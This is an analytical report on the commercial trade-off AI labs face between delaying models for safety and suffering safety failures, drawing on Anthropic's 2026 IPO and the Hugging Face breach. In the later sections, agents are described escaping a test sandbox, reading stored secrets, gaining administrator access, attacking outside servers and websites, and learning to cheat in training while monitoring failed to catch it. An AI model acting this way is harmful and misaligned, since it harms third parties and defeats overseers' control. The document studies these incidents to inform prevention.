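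The judgement that Anthropic's models were behind did not last long. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by late October Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available and expected an impressive fourth quarter. A forecaster he quoted was less sure. The forecaster had bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026 and had written the bet off as lost, but now gave himself about a 30 per cent chance of winning.

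### Autumn 2026 as a test

OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back models in autumn 2026 while Google was releasing Gemini 4. If such delays were very damaging, some of the two labs' customers and investors should have moved to Google.

But Google was not well placed to benefit. It gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, and Mowshowitz wrote in late October that the model was still in its evaluation period and was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. Customers tired of waiting for GPT-6.1 had more reason to choose Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a week before OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in the same months, so probably neither gained much on the other.

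Revenue figures do not yet cover the autumn delays. Anthropic's accounts in the amended prospectus end on 30 September, and the company left October's run-rate (revenue expressed as an annual figure) blank. Spending data from Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, describes August, before the delays. Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform that month, although open models processed more than half of the text.

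#### What investors paid

Anthropic's valuation moved a great deal that autumn, mostly in response to financial news. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed some of its results at an investor event. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets lowered the company's valuation by only about 4 per cent on the third-quarter revenue figure because traders already knew that its models had been through a difficult period.

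| Date (2026) | Approximate value of Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $2 trillion | A figure that shareholders were floating |
| 26 October | $1.5 trillion | Estimates by some investors after seeing financial details |
| 18 November | $1.5 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share |
| 19 November, opening | $2 trillion | First trade at $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $1.75 trillion | Just over $97 a share |

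Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed at least one delay before investors bought shares, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company still sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed on 10 November. Its shares then rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced further delays.

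These prices are poor evidence that delay is free, because the effect of a short delay would be too small to see. If a six-week delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discounted those profits by 10 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 1.2 per cent less, or about $17 billion at the offer price. The shares moved far more than that on their first day of trading, opening 34 per cent above the offer price and closing 17 per cent above it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. The offering also included only about 7 per cent of the outstanding shares, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price.

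If investors had thought Anthropic was permanently losing its place among the leading labs, the effect would have been much larger than 1 per cent. The rise on 30 November makes it unlikely that they thought so, though a few weeks of trading in a newly listed share cannot rule it out. Alphabet's share price would be an even weaker test, because Google's advertising business is so large that a modest gain in AI customers would barely affect the price.

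A falling share price would also put little direct pressure on Anthropic to speed up. Its co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that its public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as necessary and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

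### How easily customers leave and return

Most Claude customers pay by usage, and many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time because they have no long-term contract, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If an average customer among those five had gone elsewhere for six weeks in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $390 million in revenue.

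Most large companies in the a16z survey already used or were testing at least three model families, so they could return to a lab as soon as its new model arrived. If they did, the lab would lose their spending only for roughly the length of the delay. Developers on Vercel changed their habits quickly. Open models processed 13 per cent of the platform's text in April and more than half in August. Much of this text may have come from new work rather than work taken from Claude, since Anthropic still received most of the money.

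*Anthropic* (2026), a note from the investor-data firm PitchBook, takes the opposite view of switching. It argues that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months but that switching costs last. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their compliance rules and the automated systems that test and release their software, and replacing the model would not undo all of that. PitchBook put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 per cent. PitchBook's half-life for leads is much longer than Epoch's seven weeks, perhaps because a model can lose first place long before rivals wipe out its whole advantage.

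Anthropic's own figures partly support PitchBook. In the third quarter, more than half of the customers who had spent at least $100,000 over a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Existing customers' total spending also increased about ninefold in a year, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. However, that figure can hide many departures if a few very large accounts grow enough to outweigh them.

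High switching costs would protect a late lab's existing customers but make lost ones harder to win back. A delay would then matter most with companies still choosing their main supplier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, about 210 a week. At that rate, more than 1,200 customers might reach that level of spending during a six-week delay. A rival with a better model could win some of them and keep them for years.

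### The case for common standards

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that holding back is expensive. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Yet the company had already disclosed a delay, and it announced more in November without waiting for a rule. Its leaders evidently thought it could withstand a delay of that size, even if they feared longer ones.

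OpenAI uses the cost of delay to argue for common standards, such as the industry-wide gates it proposed in November. Careful labs can lose customers if their competitors don't also wait, and requiring every lab to wait would remove the advantage of skipping safety work. Delay would still cost labs money under a shared rule, because new models would earn revenue later while chip payments would still be due on time.

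Growing demand makes the remaining loss from a delay easier to bear. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI while usage keeps growing at its current pace. In such a market, labs can sell more each quarter even if their next models arrive late.

If a rule applied only to American labs, they would still face competition from developers of open models elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

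## What does a lab lose by doing too little safety research?

So far, labs whose safety work fell short have lost research time and some goodwill, but there is no clear sign that they lost many customers. The break-ins of 2026 delayed OpenAI's largest training run and led Anthropic to pause part of its training. A worse failure could harm a lab far more than any delay would, though rivals and the public would suffer much of the harm.

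### Weighing a delay against a failure

Anyone who thinks slow safety research is too expensive has to compare its cost with the cost of the failures it might have prevented. On commercial grounds alone, extra safety work justifies a delay if:

fall in the chance of a failure × cost of the failure to the lab > cost of the delay

Anthropic would have earned about $2.75 billion less in the third quarter if all its growth had come six weeks late. Extra safety research that caused this delay and lowered the chance of a serious failure by five percentage points would pay for itself only if the failure would have cost the lab more than $55 billion (2.75 / 0.05), nearly 4 per cent of Anthropic's value at its offer price. For a one-week delay, the figure would be about $10 billion.

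Nobody can measure how much a particular study lowers the chance of a failure, but the incidents of 2026 give some idea of what a lab loses from a moderate failure.

### What the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI

In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, says the company delayed training runs, locked away the weights of the internal model mainly responsible, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI did not say how much money any of this cost.

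The agents had also disrupted OpenAI itself in early July, when their heavy activity knocked out an internal software service that engineers had to rebuild. The agents later read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

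Some costs will continue, including the new monitoring, which OpenAI is paying for itself instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But the breach did not cause all the new spending. OpenAI stressed that its measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra's hacking ability would have required stricter security even without the breach.

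Hugging Face had a claim on OpenAI too, since the agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for several remedies, including $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Even if OpenAI had agreed in full, the sum would have been small for a frontier lab, since Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months average about $200 million a day.

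Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, but according to Axios that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Constantin noted that Europe's rules on reporting incidents might not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

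### Customers, investors and staff

OpenAI said the breach did not affect customer data or product availability, so most customers had no direct reason to leave. OpenAI publishes no quarterly accounts that would show whether any did. Few seem to have left, since Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach.

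Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins in the same quarter, and its revenue still rose by almost half. Growth slowed, but none of the explanations Mowshowitz considered involved the break-ins. Customers also had new products to try. Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Two months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, KTVU reported.

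The clearest customer complaints about safety in 2026 were that Anthropic was too cautious. Some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Fable 5, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*. The best-documented loss of a customer came in February, when President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

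These cases are weak evidence of how customers would react if a lab's model harmed them directly, because the victims of the 2026 break-ins were mostly outside organisations that the agents came across during tests. Two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If a Claude agent damaged one of these clients' systems and that client left, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion a quarter, based on its third-quarter revenue and assuming the two spend equal amounts.

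Staff reacted more visibly than customers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly after the Hugging Face breach. At OpenAI, the head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers also left around the time of its August pause, though they may have had other reasons.

A lab can lose further goodwill by not disclosing incidents. In September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI but said publicly that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. A company with a record of such incidents may attract suspicion even when nobody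 can prove it was responsible.

A convincing response can repair some of the damage. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said its strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes much larger losses than any lab has suffered so far. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and that it might fail to identify abilities it should restrict. If it discovered such an ability only after release, it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". Withdrawing a model would probably cost more than releasing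 it late, because customers would already have built products on it.

Lawsuits are another risk. CBS News reported that Anthropic expects people could sue over harm its models cause and doubts the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. The company would have to pay for any uninsured loss itself, and victims would bear whatever exceeded its assets.

That limit weakens the commercial case for preventing the worst outcomes. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whether a failure costs society $2 trillion or far more. Mowshowitz similarly pointed out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else.

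Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. Anthropic therefore treats automating safety research as a business risk, but it does not estimate the likely loss.

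Anthropic's list of risks for investors ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The list's length doesn't show how likely the risks are, but not all of them are hypothetical. Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

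### When one lab's failure hurts the others

Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. A lab's safety work therefore protects its rivals too, but even a lab that does everything right can be hurt by their mistakes.

Suppose five labs each have a 10 per cent chance a year of causing an incident that sets off a backlash against all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident a year is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If one lab halves its own risk, the chance falls to about 38 per cent. If all five halve their risk, it falls to about 23 per cent.

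The careful lab in this example does all the extra work but gets only a fifth of the benefit, because each of its four rivals gains as much from the lower chance of a backlash. It might reasonably decide that the delay is not worth it, even when the five labs together would gain. This is a commercial argument for common standards, and it holds even if the labs don't care about the public. Anthropic made a related argument when it dropped its pledge to pause alone, writing that what matters from society's point of view is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" (Anthropic, 2026).

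The example exaggerates the problem if the lab that causes an incident suffers most from it. OpenAI, unlike its rivals, had to secure its systems, delay training and answer to Hugging Face. Rivals might even gain customers from another lab's failure. But the risks are probably correlated, since labs train and test their models in similar ways. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own models within two months of OpenAI's announcement.

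Within days of that announcement, companies that had nothing to do with the breach were worrying about new rules. OpenAI's closed models had caused the incident, but many people feared that open models, whose guardrails users can sometimes remove, would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Developers of open models faced the threat of a ban. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the American government not to impose one, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed later, while Anthropic did not.

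### Would slower research have prevented the break-ins?

Slower, human-directed research would probably not have prevented most of the 2026 break-ins. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a test run by an outside security firm, and Anthropic's models also got out through badly configured tests. In one of Google's three cases, Gemini guessed passwords. Better alignment might have kept these models from using the access they found, but a correct setup would have stopped them sooner and more cheaply.

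OpenAI's published investigation makes it possible to separate the causes of the Hugging Face breach.

| What went wrong | What might have prevented it | Did it need new research? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors did not cover the test | Running the monitors OpenAI already used elsewhere | Probably little |
| The test lacked the protections customers get | Using the same instructions and controls | No |
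| Staff let the test continue after an alert | Clearer rules on who must stop a test | No |
| The sandbox contained unknown software flaws | More security testing | Security engineering |
| Many tasks were beyond any model's ability | Checking the tasks and letting agents stop safely | Some |
| Training had rewarded similar cheating | Better graders and earlier detection | Yes |

The missing protections made a large difference. In later tests on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and setup that ChatGPT users get could cut how often it attacked computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had expanded the monitoring since the breach and knew what to look for.

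People were already in charge when OpenAI had the least to lose by stopping the evaluation. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Stopping it then would have lost OpenAI one set of test results. Continuing contributed to a breach that helped hold up its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and in its account of the lessons that they "should have".

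Careful researchers might have made more difference in designing the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A reviewer, in a matter of days, might have removed those tasks or rewarded agents for giving up. However, removing the hardest tasks would also have made it harder to measure what the models could do.

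Of these problems, the one in training depended most on safety research. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Automated monitors did much of the searching, so a lab that insisted on human direction could have done the same work quickly. But someone first had to suspect that agents were learning to probe the systems around them, and OpenAI improved its monitors to recognise that behaviour only after the breach.
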